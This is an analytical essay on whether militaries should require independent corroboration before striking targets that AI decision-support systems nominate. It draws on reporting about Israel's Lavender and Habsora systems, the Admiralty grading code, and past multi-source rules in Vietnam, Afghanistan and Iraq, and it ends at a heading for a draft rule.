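# Requiring Independent Corroboration Before Striking Targets Nominated by an Algorithm

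## What a corroboration rule asks for

Armed forces have begun to use software that proposes people, buildings and vehicles as targets, and a human then approves or rejects each one. These proposals are called machine nominations. The software is a decision-support system, meaning that it sorts, scores or recommends for a human decision-maker but does not release weapons itself. Under a corroboration rule, the human may approve a strike only if the military has evidence for the nomination from a source the software has not already used. The rule is meant to catch false positives, the civilians and civilian objects that the software has wrongly classed as targets.

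How strict a corroboration rule is depends on what counts as a source and which claim about the target the source is meant to support. An invented case illustrates both points.

### From data to approval

An army is fighting an armed group in a town. One resident drives a delivery van. The army's signals unit intercepts phone traffic across the town and records which numbers called which, when, and from roughly where. Drones photograph the streets, and analysts tag what the photographs show. The call records and tagged photographs go into one database.

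The driver's number has exchanged calls with two phones tagged "supply cell". He has changed handsets three times in a year. His van appears in eleven drone images outside a warehouse tagged "arms store". A model the army trained on records of known members of the group uses these entries to score him 87 out of 100. The threshold is 80, so his name comes up on an analyst's screen, with the score and the entries that raised it most. The analyst finds nothing odd in them and writes in the target folder that signals and imagery both point to membership. An officer reads the folder and approves.

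Few details of real systems are public, but the best-known account describes something similar. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses the Israeli system Lavender as an illustration. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Accounts of how Israel used it conflict, and Wolf does not treat the report as established fact. Such a rating would rest on what Wolf calls proxy features, which are traits that occur more often among fighters but do not make anyone a fighter. Press reports gave the examples of sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. The driver's handsets and parking spot are also proxy features.

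*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's sequence for planned strikes, which has more steps than the example. Staff discover an entity, build a folder on it, check the quality of the intelligence and validate the entity as a lawful target. They then nominate it for engagement and get the commander's approval, and the attacking unit positively identifies it just before the strike. NATO therefore uses "nomination" for a late step that people perform, whereas a machine nomination usually enters at discovery. An article in JUSTICE, a legal periodical, likewise places the Israeli military's use of AI systems in the early intelligence-gathering phase, with corroboration and oversight coming later. How much protection that corroboration gives depends on what people count as corroboration.

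### Sources, reports and disciplines

Intelligence services sort their work into collection disciplines, or ways of gathering information. The main ones here are signals intelligence (SIGINT), which includes the driver's phone records; imagery intelligence (IMINT), which includes the drone photographs; human intelligence (HUMINT), which comes from people such as informants; and open-source intelligence (OSINT), which comes from public material. A source is the origin of a piece of information, such as one informant, one intercepted phone or one sensor. A report is a document that passes the information on.

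Several reports can rest on one piece of evidence. Suppose the signals unit writes up one of the driver's calls and a neighbouring brigade copies the passage into its weekly summary. The folder then contains reports from two headquarters, but both come from the same intercepted call. A model's features can also share a source. For illustration, Wolf supposes that a person who shows all ten of a model's features is a target 90 per cent of the time, and a person who shows nine is a target perhaps 80 or 75 per cent of the time. The extra features raise the probability, but all ten could come from one phone's records, and if the army has attributed that phone to the wrong man, all ten are wrong about him.

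The model only combines phone records and image tags that the army already had, so its score is not a source either. An analyst who counts the score as one source and the phone records as another counts the phone records twice.

### Corroboration and independence

Corroboration is further evidence that supports the same claim about a target as the evidence already held. The definition leaves open whether the new evidence might be wrong for the same reason as the old. That is a matter of independence. Two sources are independent if, given what the target really is, an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Write C for the fact that a man is a civilian, and E₁ and E₂ for the events that each source wrongly points to him as a fighter. Independence then requires

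P(E₂ | E₁, C) = P(E₂ | C),

with a matching condition for fighters whom a source wrongly clears. The words "given what the target really is" do necessary work. Two good sources will often agree simply because both are right, and agreement of that kind is no mark against them. The question is whether they go wrong together.

The driver's folder draws on two disciplines, imagery and signals, which may well both be wrong for the same reason. A year earlier, an informant told the army that the armed group kept weapons in the warehouse. On his word, imagery analysts tagged the building, and signals analysts tagged the phones regularly inside it as the supply cell. If the informant was mistaken, or had a grudge against the wholesaler who owns the warehouse, then the driver has been phoning grocers and the photographs show a van collecting flour. The intercepts and photographs would be accurate,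 but the tags used to interpret them would rest on one false human report that appears nowhere in the folder. To find the error, someone would need the tags' provenance, which is the record of where they came from and what happened to them afterward.

Now suppose the informant was right and there are weapons behind the flour. A delivery driver would still phone the people who run the warehouse and park outside. The phone records and the photographs are now separate all the way back to the sensor, but both wrongly suggest that he is a member, because his job makes him resemble one in any data about contacts and movements. This also violates the definition, since imagery is more likely to flag the civilians whom phone records wrongly flag. A clean provenance record can therefore rule out one kind of shared error while leaving another in place.

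### Four claims behind one strike

A strike on a person rests on four separate claims, and the army's evidence for each of them may come from a different place.

| Claim | Question | What the army holds on the driver | Further evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Is this man a fighter? | Calls to tagged phones; van at a tagged warehouse | A witness who has seen him move weapons for the group |
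| Identity | Is the man in view the man in the records? | A phone number registered in his name | A match between his face and a reliable photograph |
| Location | Is he there? | The position of his phone | Drone video of him entering the house |
| Currency | Is it still true? | The dates on the entries | Fresh evidence for each of the other claims, shortly before the strike |

A soldier who meets someone face to face rarely has to separate status from identity. As Wolf points out, the soldier needs either to classify the person as a member of the enemy force or, if the order names an individual, to recognise that individual, but not both. When software scores people from their records, someone must also match the record to the right person. An army might classify a man by his digital footprint, identify him with surveillance cameras and locate him through mobile phone triangulation. If the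 driver has given an old phone to his brother, the brother may have made the calls that produced the score of 87, while the strike hits the driver's house.

Evidence for one claim about a target does not support the other claims. Drone video of the driver walking through his front door comes from a different discipline than the phone fix and is strong evidence of where he is, but it doesn't show whether he is a fighter, since civilians go home too. The same limit applies to the Israeli system Habsora, which Sari gives as an example of automated corroboration. It reportedly cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that an already flagged phone number is at a particular address. That match corroborates the phone's location but adds nothing to the reasons for flagging the number. Positive identification can leave a similar gap. Sari cites the legal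 scholar Merel Ekelhof's observation that a single intelligence source may sometimes satisfy the procedure without showing that the object is a lawful target.

In the reported use of Lavender, the human check was whether the nominated person was male, which is very weak evidence that someone is a combatant. Operators removed any woman from the list because they assumed the machine had made an error, but every civilian man the model had nominated stayed on it.

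All the other claims must also be current. NATO staff validate a target as the folder depicts it, and Sari notes that the strike may come days, weeks or longer afterwards. In that time the driver may sell his phone or move house, and a real member may leave the group. A new fix on the phone an hour before the attack updates the evidence on location but not the evidence on status.

### What a rule has to settle

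Anyone who drafts a corroboration rule has to decide how many sources to require, of what kind, separate from what, and in support of which claim. Under a loose rule, such as "two sources" or "two disciplines", the phone records and the drone images would be enough to approve the driver as a target. Denmark's military manual, as Sari reports it, requires the intelligence on a target to comprise multiple and preferably independent types of information. That wording concerns targets in general, not nominations by software. It requires more than one type of information but does not require the types to be independent.

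A rule requiring "one source that the model did not use" would stop the folder, because everything in it went through the model. But someone would still have to decide what counts as use. The informant's report on the warehouse was not an input to the driver's score, but the tags it produced were. The informant may also have named some of the "known members" whose records the army used to train the model. If an officer now asked him about the driver, the folder would gain its first HUMINT report, but that report would come from a man whose earlier information had already contributed to the score.

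"Separate" can also be read more or less strictly. On the weakest reading, a second look at the model's inputs is enough. Wolf calls this a human plausibility test. An operator views the proposed target, perhaps with some of the underlying data, and judges whether it looks right. Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could retrace the whole classification in the time military operations allow. A second look might catch a mistyped number or a photograph of the wrong van. But it adds no new observation to the folder, so under the definition above it checks the evidence without corroborating it.

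A stronger version requires a new source of the same type that the model did not use. For the driver, this could be an intercept from a phone that was not in the database, in which a member of the group discusses him by name. This guards against errors specific to his own phone, but not against errors common to phone evidence, such as borrowed handsets or misinformed speakers.

The most demanding version of the rule requires evidence from an intelligence discipline that the model did not use. The driver's score already draws on signals and imagery, so more drone footage would not qualify. The army would need information from a person who knows him or public material that names him. Most faults in phone and camera data would not affect such evidence, but it may still not be independent, as the example of the informant with the grudge shows.

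Wolf makes a slightly different distinction, between re-examining the model's data and applying features that the model has not used. A new feature can come from an old source, as when an operator looks up a man's sex in a population register that also supplied data to the model. Wolf also acknowledges that any added check makes each nomination take longer, and that operators will reject some people who really are fighters.

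There are three positions on how much corroboration a military should require. Supporters of a fixed requirement want at least one source from outside the model before any approval, though few published texts set a number specifically for machine nominations. Others would keep to the legal duty to verify targets, which sets no number, and let the amount of evidence vary with the circumstances. A third group defends upstream fusion, in which data from several sources is merged before the result reaches the approving officer. They hold that a nomination built from phone, image and location data together is already corroborated when it arrives. The disagreement is about how many wrongful strikes a second source would prevent, and whether anyone can still show that two sources are independent once shared collection, databases and models have mixed them.

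## Two-source requirements in intelligence and targeting before AI

Intelligence services wanted more than one source for important claims long before software began to propose targets, and they built that preference into how they grade reports. Some armed forces and security services also set a minimum number of sources for arresting a person or listing a target. These minimums are the nearest precedents for requiring corroboration of targets nominated by an algorithm, although officials who describe them seldom explain how anyone established that the sources were independent.

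### The Admiralty code

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a system for grading incoming reports. NATO and Commonwealth forces still use it, and it is called the Admiralty code or NATO system. Whoever processes a report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
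|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record. A new informant gets an F because nobody can rate him yet, so F is not a worse mark than E. The number reflects how well the claim fits what the service already knows, and a 6 means there is nothing to compare it with. Graders are supposed to make the two judgments separately, since a trusted source may pass on a rumour and a habitual liar may tell the truth. In the invented case of the delivery driver, the informant who reported weapons in the warehouse might get a C and his report a 3. The service would then circulate the report as C3, and a different analyst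 would often decide how much weight to give it.

A report needs corroboration to be graded 1. According to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), NATO's 2003 standard gave a report that grade if it came from a different source than the information the service already held on the subject. The US Army's field manual FM 2-22.3, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, is stricter. It requires the information to be logical, consistent with other relevant information and confirmed by independent sources. If a second resident reports weapons in the warehouse only because the informant told him about them, a grader could perhaps award a 1 under the NATO wording, since the resident is a different source. Under the Army's wording the grader should not, because the resident would be repeating any mistake the informant made.

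A later reader sees only the grade, and "C1" doesn't identify the confirming source, so the reader can't check whether it was separate from the first. The code also sets no minimum grade for acting on a report, so a commander who acts on a C3 report breaks none of its rules.

### How analysts use the grades

According to Kelly and colleagues, Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that people grading intelligence mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Ten years later Miron, Patten and Halpin reported signs that graders used the source's reliability as a cue to the information's credibility, but not the reverse. Some of this matching may be justified, since sources with good records tend to supply information that checks out. But a grader who awards a 1 because he trusts the source marks the information as confirmed when it hasn't been.

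Readers of the grades are not very consistent either. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains to read graded reports about two camps and choose the camp more likely to be attacked. The captains also assigned a probability to each grade. In a third of cases the probabilities did not match the choices, because they either favored the other camp or were the same for both grades.

In 2023, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu asked small samples of intelligence analysts to judge, twice, how likely graded information was to be accurate. Analysts' two judgements were closer when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. Kelly, who worked with three of the same researchers, suspected that the scoring method had produced this result, because it counted a given discrepancy as a larger error in the middle of the scale than near the ends. Her team used a different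 scoring method to test 74 Canadian and British analysts, who were least consistent when the letter and number agreed. However, the new method mildly penalises extreme answers, which may have caused some of the reversal. It is still unsettled whether mixed grades make analysts less consistent.

In the same experiment, both the letter and the number strongly affected how the analysts rated information, and the number made a bigger difference when the source was reliable. The analysts thought E1 information, from an unreliable source but confirmed by others, somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5 information, which came from a completely reliable source but looked improbable. That difference was modest, and it did not appear for less extreme pairs of codes or among 175 members of the public who did the same task. The more accurate the analysts expected information to be, the more likely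 they were to say they would use it, so an undeserved 1 can make analysts more likely to use information that has not been confirmed. The participants saw the codes without reports, so the experiment could not test whether analysts award a 1 correctly.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) summarises an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin on how people treat redundant evidence. Participants played analysts and used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which the user lists hypotheses across the top of a grid and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Two of the items were perfectly correlated, so the second added nothing to the first. Participants tended to rate them as if they were fully independent, and the tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the redundancy more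 obvious. The participants were not professionals handling informants, and the evidence was statistical. But an analyst who holds two reports from one undisclosed informant has less chance of spotting the overlap than the participants did.

Karvetski and Mandel also ran their own study, in which 227 Canadian graduates had to decide between two hypotheses about a suspect. The evidence came from two people who claimed to know him, and each report carried an Admiralty grade. Participants had already assigned probabilities to the grades, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude. Whether or not they used the technique, participants changed their minds less than their own probabilities implied. A rule that only counts sources therefore doesn't correct for the fact that people can give too little weight to two separate reports and too much to two copies of the same one.

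### American standards for written analysis

US intelligence agencies follow two directives on sourcing, neither of which sets a minimum number of sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of the sources behind their judgments. Relevant factors include possible deception, the age of the information, and the source's access, motives and bias. Directive 206 requires analysts to cite those sources in the products they distribute. Together, the directives encourage analysts to summarize the overall strength of their sources.

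An analyst can therefore base a conclusion on a single source if the reader can see that there is only one. In the driver's folder, full disclosure could have been more useful than a count. An officer who read that the "arms store" and "supply cell" tags both rested on one informant's word would have known what to ask next. But the directives govern written analysis and do not set how much evidence a commander needs for a strike.

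### Three reports in Vietnam

Phoenix (Phung Hoang in Vietnamese) was a South Vietnamese programme that the United States supported with advisers and money. It became official in 1968 and ended with the Paris Agreements of January 1973. It targeted what the Americans called the Viet Cong infrastructure, the leaders and organisers of the Communist movement's political apparatus. Several police, army and militia services had been collecting intelligence on these people without much coordination. Phoenix brought their reports together in district and provincial centres.

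American officials described a minimum of three reports in the Phoenix programme in Vietnam. The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973) is a briefing package that staff wrote for William Colby before his Senate confirmation hearings. It states that a Vietnamese official, usually the province chief, could sign an arrest order only after at least three separate intelligence reports had come in from different agencies. Colby, who had overseen American support for the programme from November 1968, gave a similar account in Vietnam: Television History's *Interview with William Egan Colby* (1981). He recalled that his teams needed three separate reports for a dossier, to establish who a leader was, what his job was and where he was. He wanted to prevent the authorities from acting on a mere accusation of being a communist.

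The rule applied to arrests of suspects who lived among the population, not to killings. The CIA counted 26,369 members of the infrastructure killed between 1968 and 1972, almost a third of those it listed as killed, captured or persuaded to defect. The agency's staff wrote that most of them died in military operations, and Colby recalled that officials checked the names of the dead against their files after a battle. Phoenix is therefore a precedent for requiring corroboration before detention, which, unlike a strike, allows a later review that can correct some mistakes. On paper, the province chief had three days to review a detainee's dossier, and a provincial committee then had seven days to sentence him, release him or refer him for trial.

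Three reports could also come from fewer than three sources. The rule counted agencies, and one informant could tell the same story to the police and the army. Agencies that shared a centre could also pick up a tip from one another and each write it up. Phoenix pooled reports, which made them easier to compare but also made it easier for one report to turn into several. In a historical essay, Readex, a publisher of digital archives, writes that three witnesses were "technically required" to justify detention. That would be a stricter rule, because it counts people rather than agencies.

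The programme also gave local officials reasons to treat the requirement as a formality. The South Vietnamese government set quotas for each area. Informants could earn more for more valuable information. If the police arrested someone without a warrant, an official could "correct" this by issuing one afterwards. In 1970, the programme began to count a capture only if the detainee was sentenced or detained for at least a year, which reduced the credit for arresting people whom the committee would soon release.

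The CIA and Colby were defending the programme when they described the rule. The agency conceded "regrettable excesses", and Colby would not claim that nobody had been wrongfully killed. When the interviewer asked how he could be sure that his directives worked, he pointed to the roughly five hundred American advisers in the field. Neither he nor the agency said how many dossiers contained three reports, or how many contained reports with three separate origins. The documents show that officials described a three-report standard, but not that the provinces followed it.

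### Two human sources in Afghanistan

By 2009 the US military had a sourcing standard for its list of people it could kill or capture in Afghanistan. Two American generals described part of the classified rules of engagement there to Senate staff. *Afghanistan's Narco War* (2009), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report, published their account. The generals said the military could put drug traffickers with proven links to the insurgency on its "joint integrated prioritized target list", and that adding a name required "two verifiable human sources and substantial additional evidence". One officer said the list had 367 "kill or capture" targets, including 50 traffickers.

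The standard's exact wording determines what evidence would pass. It required human sources, so two intercepted phones would not be enough. "Verifiable" suggests that someone could check a source, but the generals did not explain whether this meant checking his existence, his access to the facts or his story. The word also does not mean "credible", which is a judgment that the source deserves belief, or "independent". Two informants from one family could both be verifiable and still be repeating what the same cousin told them.

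The last part of the standard required evidence beyond the two informants. *U.S. Military Working to 'Kill or Capture' 50 Taliban Drug Lords* (Ross, Esposito and Schecter, 2009), an ABC News report, gave this as "additional evidence", without the word "substantial". Under that wording, almost any extra item in the folder would satisfy the rule.

The Americans had good reason to distrust a single informant. The committee's staff observed that it was easy to accuse someone of drug dealing in Afghanistan but hard to prove or disprove the charge, and they described traffickers who bribed and intimidated the police. A rival or a corrupt official could easily denounce a man to the Americans, and requiring a second person and further evidence would make this harder. The generals did not say whether that was why they had the rule.

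Some NATO members questioned whether killing traffickers complied with international law at all, a doubt that more sources could not settle. Two truthful witnesses might establish that a trafficker gave money to the Taliban, but whether that made him a lawful target was a legal question.

The standard the generals described applied when a name went onto the list. After that, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the military placed no restrictions on using force against that person on the battlefield. The committee's staff reported no requirement to renew the evidence, so a man might stay on the list after he stopped paying the insurgents. They also did not report how often officers met the standard. A Pentagon spokesman declined to discuss the list with Ross and colleagues.

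### The Israeli target bank

The Israeli precedent is the closest of these to a strict two-source rule. The Washington Post described it in a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. Before the Israeli military began generating targets with AI, its signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, kept a bank of Hamas and Hezbollah targets. The bank listed both people and infrastructure, with coordinates precise enough to identify a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building.

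Three people familiar with the work told the Post that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and continually update the information. Five people said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate each proposed target before it entered the bank, to ensure an attack would comply with international law.

This procedure covered more of the separate claims behind a strike than the Afghan standard did. The two sources supported the analysts' findings about the target, and refreshing kept those findings current. The lawyer could consider whether the facts, if true, made the target lawful.

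The procedure was also slow. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts could once produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, or about one a week, and that Habsora, the AI system also known as the Gospel, then generated 100 a day. Kohavi was promoting the new system, so he may have exaggerated its advantage. If his figures are roughly right, the old rule applied to very few targets, and analysts could spend days looking for a second source for each one.

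The Post's informants spoke anonymously because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Their agreement is some evidence that the two-source rule existed. But they did not say what analysts counted as independent or how many entries in the bank met the requirement.

### Errors the rules could catch

A second source guards against some errors much better than others. The table is based on each rule as officials or reporters described it and on the assumption that people followed it.

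| Error | Phoenix: three reports from different agencies | Afghanistan: two verifiable human sources and substantial additional evidence | Israeli target bank: two independent sources, refreshed continually |
|---|---|---|---|
| One informant invents a story | Weak protection if his story reaches several agencies | Better, because a second person must support it | Good |
| Several informants share a grudge | Weak protection | Depends on the additional evidence | Good if analysts know of the connection |
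| The enemy plants false information | Weak protection if it reaches several agencies | Depends on the additional evidence | Good only if analysts detect the deception |
| The name is right but the person is wrong | Some protection if the dossier records his job and whereabouts | No specific check reported | Some protection from exact location data |
| The information is out of date | No specific check reported | No specific check reported | Good |

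Counting sources is especially unreliable against deliberate deception, because an enemy who controls one false informant may control two and can tell them to agree. Evidence from another collection discipline, such as an intercept or a photograph, helps because the enemy must fake that too. The Afghan standard allowed for such evidence, whereas three informant reports could satisfy the Phoenix rule as long as they came through different agencies.

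Mistaken identity is a different problem, because every source may be accurate. Three agencies could correctly report that a man with a certain name led a village committee, and the police could still arrest someone else with the same name.

How well these rules worked also depended on who decided whether sources were separate. Under the Admiralty code, the person who grades the report decides this. In Vietnam, the province chief signed the arrest order while his province had a quota to fill, and the rule required reports from different agencies instead of an inquiry into where those reports came from. The generals in Afghanistan did not say who judged the sources. In Israel, the analysts had to confirm their own findings before two officials validated the target.

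A reviewer can correct an analyst's judgment of independence only if the folder shows where each report came from. Making that correction became harder in Israel once AI tools were in use. A former senior military official told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from AI systems. According to the NZ Herald, another doubted that even the person who prepared a report always knew the difference.

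An audit could show whether a military had followed its two-source rule. Reviewers would trace the reports in a sample of old target folders to their origins and count the folders that had two independent sources. None of the officials or journalists who described these rules cited such an audit. The most specific report about compliance concerns a separate Israeli rule for Lavender's predictions. That rule required two pieces of human-derived intelligence until the military reduced the number to one at the start of the Gaza war.

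## The case for requiring sources outside the model

A model that has learned a bad pattern nominates everyone who fits it, whereas an analyst who misjudges one man makes a single mistake. An officer who sees only the model's data has little chance of noticing the bad pattern. Supporters of a fixed rule want that officer to have some evidence that the model's error may not have affected. They also want the rule to set a minimum number of sources, because an auditor can count sources and people notice when a commander lowers the minimum. The Israeli rule for Lavender set such a minimum, and several people have described what happened after the military lowered it.

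### Lavender and its rule

Shared WhatsApp groups, frequent changes of phone or address, and being named in Hamas's own files could all raise a person's Lavender score, three people familiar with the system told the Washington Post, according to NZ Herald. A man's name in a Hamas file may be fairly direct evidence of membership, but a new phone number is hardly evidence at all in a war. An officer who sees only the total score can't tell which inputs produced it.

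Human Rights Watch, in a question-and-answer document on Israeli digital tools, explains how such a score probably arises. In February 2023, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 presented a tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. It used a technique called positive unlabeled learning. The algorithm receives data on people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group and on a much larger population that nobody has labelled. It looks for characteristics the suspects share, then searches the larger population for others who have them. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

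Two people told the Post that the rule required two pieces of "human-derived" intelligence and that this was cut to one during the war. "Human-derived" could mean intelligence from informants, which would be a different kind of source from phone and chat data. It could also mean anything a human analyst produced. On that reading, an analyst could find a man's name in the Hamas files, write a note about it and count the note as one piece, even though the same entry had already raised the man's score. As the two people described it, the rule also did not require the pieces to be independent of each other.

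Fewer people described what followed. One soldier said that in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male. This person thought the original halving of the intelligence work was acceptable in a war, but objected that soldiers then "sometimes cut all the work".

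Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report for +972 was similar. He spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting, according to the news site Common Dreams. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that he and others spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Two outlets therefore report this check, but both kept their sources anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether two people described it or one person spoke to both.

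The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied that it has AI that picks out terrorists or predicts who is one. It described its information systems as aids for analysts, who have orders to examine targets independently. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* quotes another reply, in which the military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

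The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation. The claim about independent examinations is harder to assess. An examination would satisfy a strict corroboration rule if analysts had to add new evidence, but not if they only reviewed the data Lavender had already used.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both accounts may be true: the military may be describing how its staff should use the tools, and the newspapers' sources how they did use them. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Cox, a former military lawyer who commented on the essay, objected that Elliott had relied uncritically on unnamed sources who might be poorly informed and biased. Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the military combined its tools with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary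 from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the systems. Nobody outside the military can say how many strikes went ahead without corroboration.

### One error, many people

Suppose that, in the invented case, several of the known members in the army's training data had also driven vans. The model may learn to associate trips to the warehouse and calls to traders with membership. It will then give high scores to the other drivers who deliver there, all for the same reason. If human analysts had assessed those drivers separately, some might have avoided the mistake.

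Real software has had faults that could spread this way. An internal audit found that some Israeli systems for processing Arabic misinterpreted key slang, two former senior military leaders told the Post. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and one person said that the system could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. Software with this weakness could cast suspicion on everyone who mentions watermelons in a call the unit intercepts, many more people than a translator would by misunderstanding one call. It is unknown whether this fault ever contributed to a strike.

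A shared error is more serious when the lists are long. Lavender's list included as many as 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. If one bad pattern accounted for 1 in 50 of them, it would put 740 people at risk, and more data of the same type would probably not clear them.

An advantage of shared errors is that engineers who find the fault can correct it for everyone at once. But they have to find it first, and the model's own data will tend to support its nominations. Outside evidence can expose the fault. If informants and captured documents keep contradicting the model's nominations of delivery drivers, the unit has a reason to check what those nominations have in common. This works only if someone collects the results. Sylvia (2025) lists a lack of post-operation assessments among the concerns about Israel's targeting tools.

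A military could find such faults with fewer resources by checking a random sample of nominations, and it should probably do that anyway. A sample can show how often the model is wrong, but until engineers fix the model, checking a sample protects only the people in it, which is the reason to require outside evidence in every case.

### What an approver can find

According to NZ Herald, Israeli analysts could double-click to see the information that had led to a prediction. In the driver's case, the officer would find a genuine call log and eleven genuine photographs, which would also be the entries that had raised his score. His calls to his sister and his deliveries to a school kitchen would not have raised it, so they might not appear on the screen. Evidence selected this way can look convincing whether or not the driver is a fighter.

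Officers may also trust the software too much. Human Rights Watch points to studies of automation bias, in which people checked automated outputs less closely and sometimes kept relying on them despite contradictory information. The same bias could weaken a corroboration requirement, because an officer who overrates the model may also dismiss an informant who disagrees with it. A rule can address part of the problem if it bars approval when outside evidence is missing, however confident the officer feels.

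An approver in that position needs what Wolf calls a classification feature that the software has not used. For example, the wholesaler's payroll might show that the driver has delivered flour for nine years, which would offer an innocent explanation for both the calls and the photographs. Rereading his call log would not add a feature, because the software has already used that data.

Wolf's own example of a new feature is the reported check that a Lavender target was male. It fits his description as long as Lavender had not already used the person's sex. He adds that the value of a new feature depends on whether it can reduce false positives and on how accurately the operator can apply it. He uses "male" to illustrate the operator's accuracy and does not assess how many false positives the check would remove. A short calculation shows why it would remove few of them. For a person the software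 has nominated,

odds of being a fighter after the check = odds before × P(male | fighter) / P(male | wrongly nominated civilian).

+972 reported that there were no known female operatives, so the numerator is about 1. The denominator is the share of men among the civilians the software wrongly nominated. A model trained on male suspects will probably nominate mostly men, which makes the denominator close to 1 as well.

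Suppose an invented batch of 1,000 nominations contains 900 fighters and 100 civilians, of whom 90 are men. The check removes the ten women but leaves the 90 civilian men. Precision, the share of nominations that are lawful targets, rises from 90 per cent to just under 91. If half of the civilians were women, the check would remove those 50 but still leave the 50 men.

A new feature therefore has to be rare among the civilians whom the model mistakes for fighters. A reliable witness's report of seeing the driver carry weapons for the group would qualify, because most van drivers don't carry weapons.

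The outside evidence also has to bear on the right claim. To trace people whom Lavender had flagged, the Israeli military obtained real-time photographs of them at home and used facial recognition to compare these with images in the database. The soldier who described this to the Post thought the matches looked accurate. But the photographs were new evidence only of identity and location, and some soldiers worried that nobody had corroborated that the people were still active members.

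### Fifty failed strikes in Iraq

An earlier American campaign shows how a military can repeat one flawed method many times. *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2003 report on the invasion of Iraq, states that the United States launched fifty air strikes against Iraqi leaders and that none killed the intended target. Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes, which had killed 42 civilians. People rather than software chose the targets, but they relied heavily on one type of data.

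American intelligence tracked some Iraqi leaders through their GPS-equipped Thuraya satellite phones. According to the manufacturer, a phone's position was accurate only to within a radius of 100 metres, so the caller could be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. On 7 April 2003, an aircraft dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in al-Mansur, a district of Baghdad, 45 minutes after word that Saddam Hussein might have entered it. The strike killed about eighteen civilians. The bombs were far more precise than the phone coordinates, with a published accuracy of 13 metres, meaning that about half should land within that distance of the aim point.

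Location was one of several weak points. Human Rights Watch could not work out how the military connected a phone to a particular user. It also thought Iraqi leaders probably expected the Americans to track their phones and might have used the phones to deceive them.

The Americans had apparently added human sources to the phone data in some of these strikes, so a rule that required only a human source might have allowed them. The Pentagon said that other sources bolstered its intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. According to Human Rights Watch, the military reportedly used human sources to verify three of the four strikes the group investigated. In al-Mansur, the source supported the phone data and was wrong. At the al-Dura farm, where the war's first strike took place, a human source had told the CIA that Saddam was there.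 He survived, and the American military, which had dropped four bombs on a supposed bunker at the farm, later acknowledged that there was no bunker.

Researchers who study strikes cannot see the attacks that commanders called off because a human source contradicted the phone data, so they tend to underestimate how much the second source helped. Human Rights Watch therefore went further than the evidence allows when it inferred that human intelligence on the leaders had been "completely unreliable".

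Commanders kept using the method, which is the clearer failure. Human Rights Watch attributed this partly to poor battle damage assessment, the review of what a strike achieved. A senior official at US Central Command told the organisation that the assessment process was "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. A corroboration rule would have the same weakness if nobody recorded whether the sources turned out to be right.

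### What published texts ask for

After the Iraq investigation, Human Rights Watch recommended that strikes "not be based solely on satellite phone intercepts." The recommendation covers only that type of evidence, does not specify how many sources a strike needs, and does not address targets nominated by software. In its document on Gaza, the organisation similarly considers mobile phone location data too inaccurate on its own for a precision attack.

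Other critics of AI targeting focus on the human decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This criticism of approval does not amount to a demand for a second source. Wolf regards new features as possible precautions, which the law requires only when feasible, and he does not set a number of sources either.

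The Lavender rule attached a number to machine nominations, although the public has only a description of the rule, not its text. Even the description shows why a number is useful. Two people could say exactly what the military had changed and when, because the required number fell from two to one. If the standard had been "adequate corroboration", officers could have accepted less evidence over time without anyone changing the wording.

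But noticing the change did not reverse it. The Post's account appeared more than a year after the war began, and some of its informants risked prosecution by speaking. When only insiders know the required number, outsiders can do little to keep it from being relaxed. Supporters of a fixed rule therefore have good reason to want it published, or at least disclosed to a body outside the chain of command.

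### Drafting a rule

A written rule that closed the gaps in the Lavender rule might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

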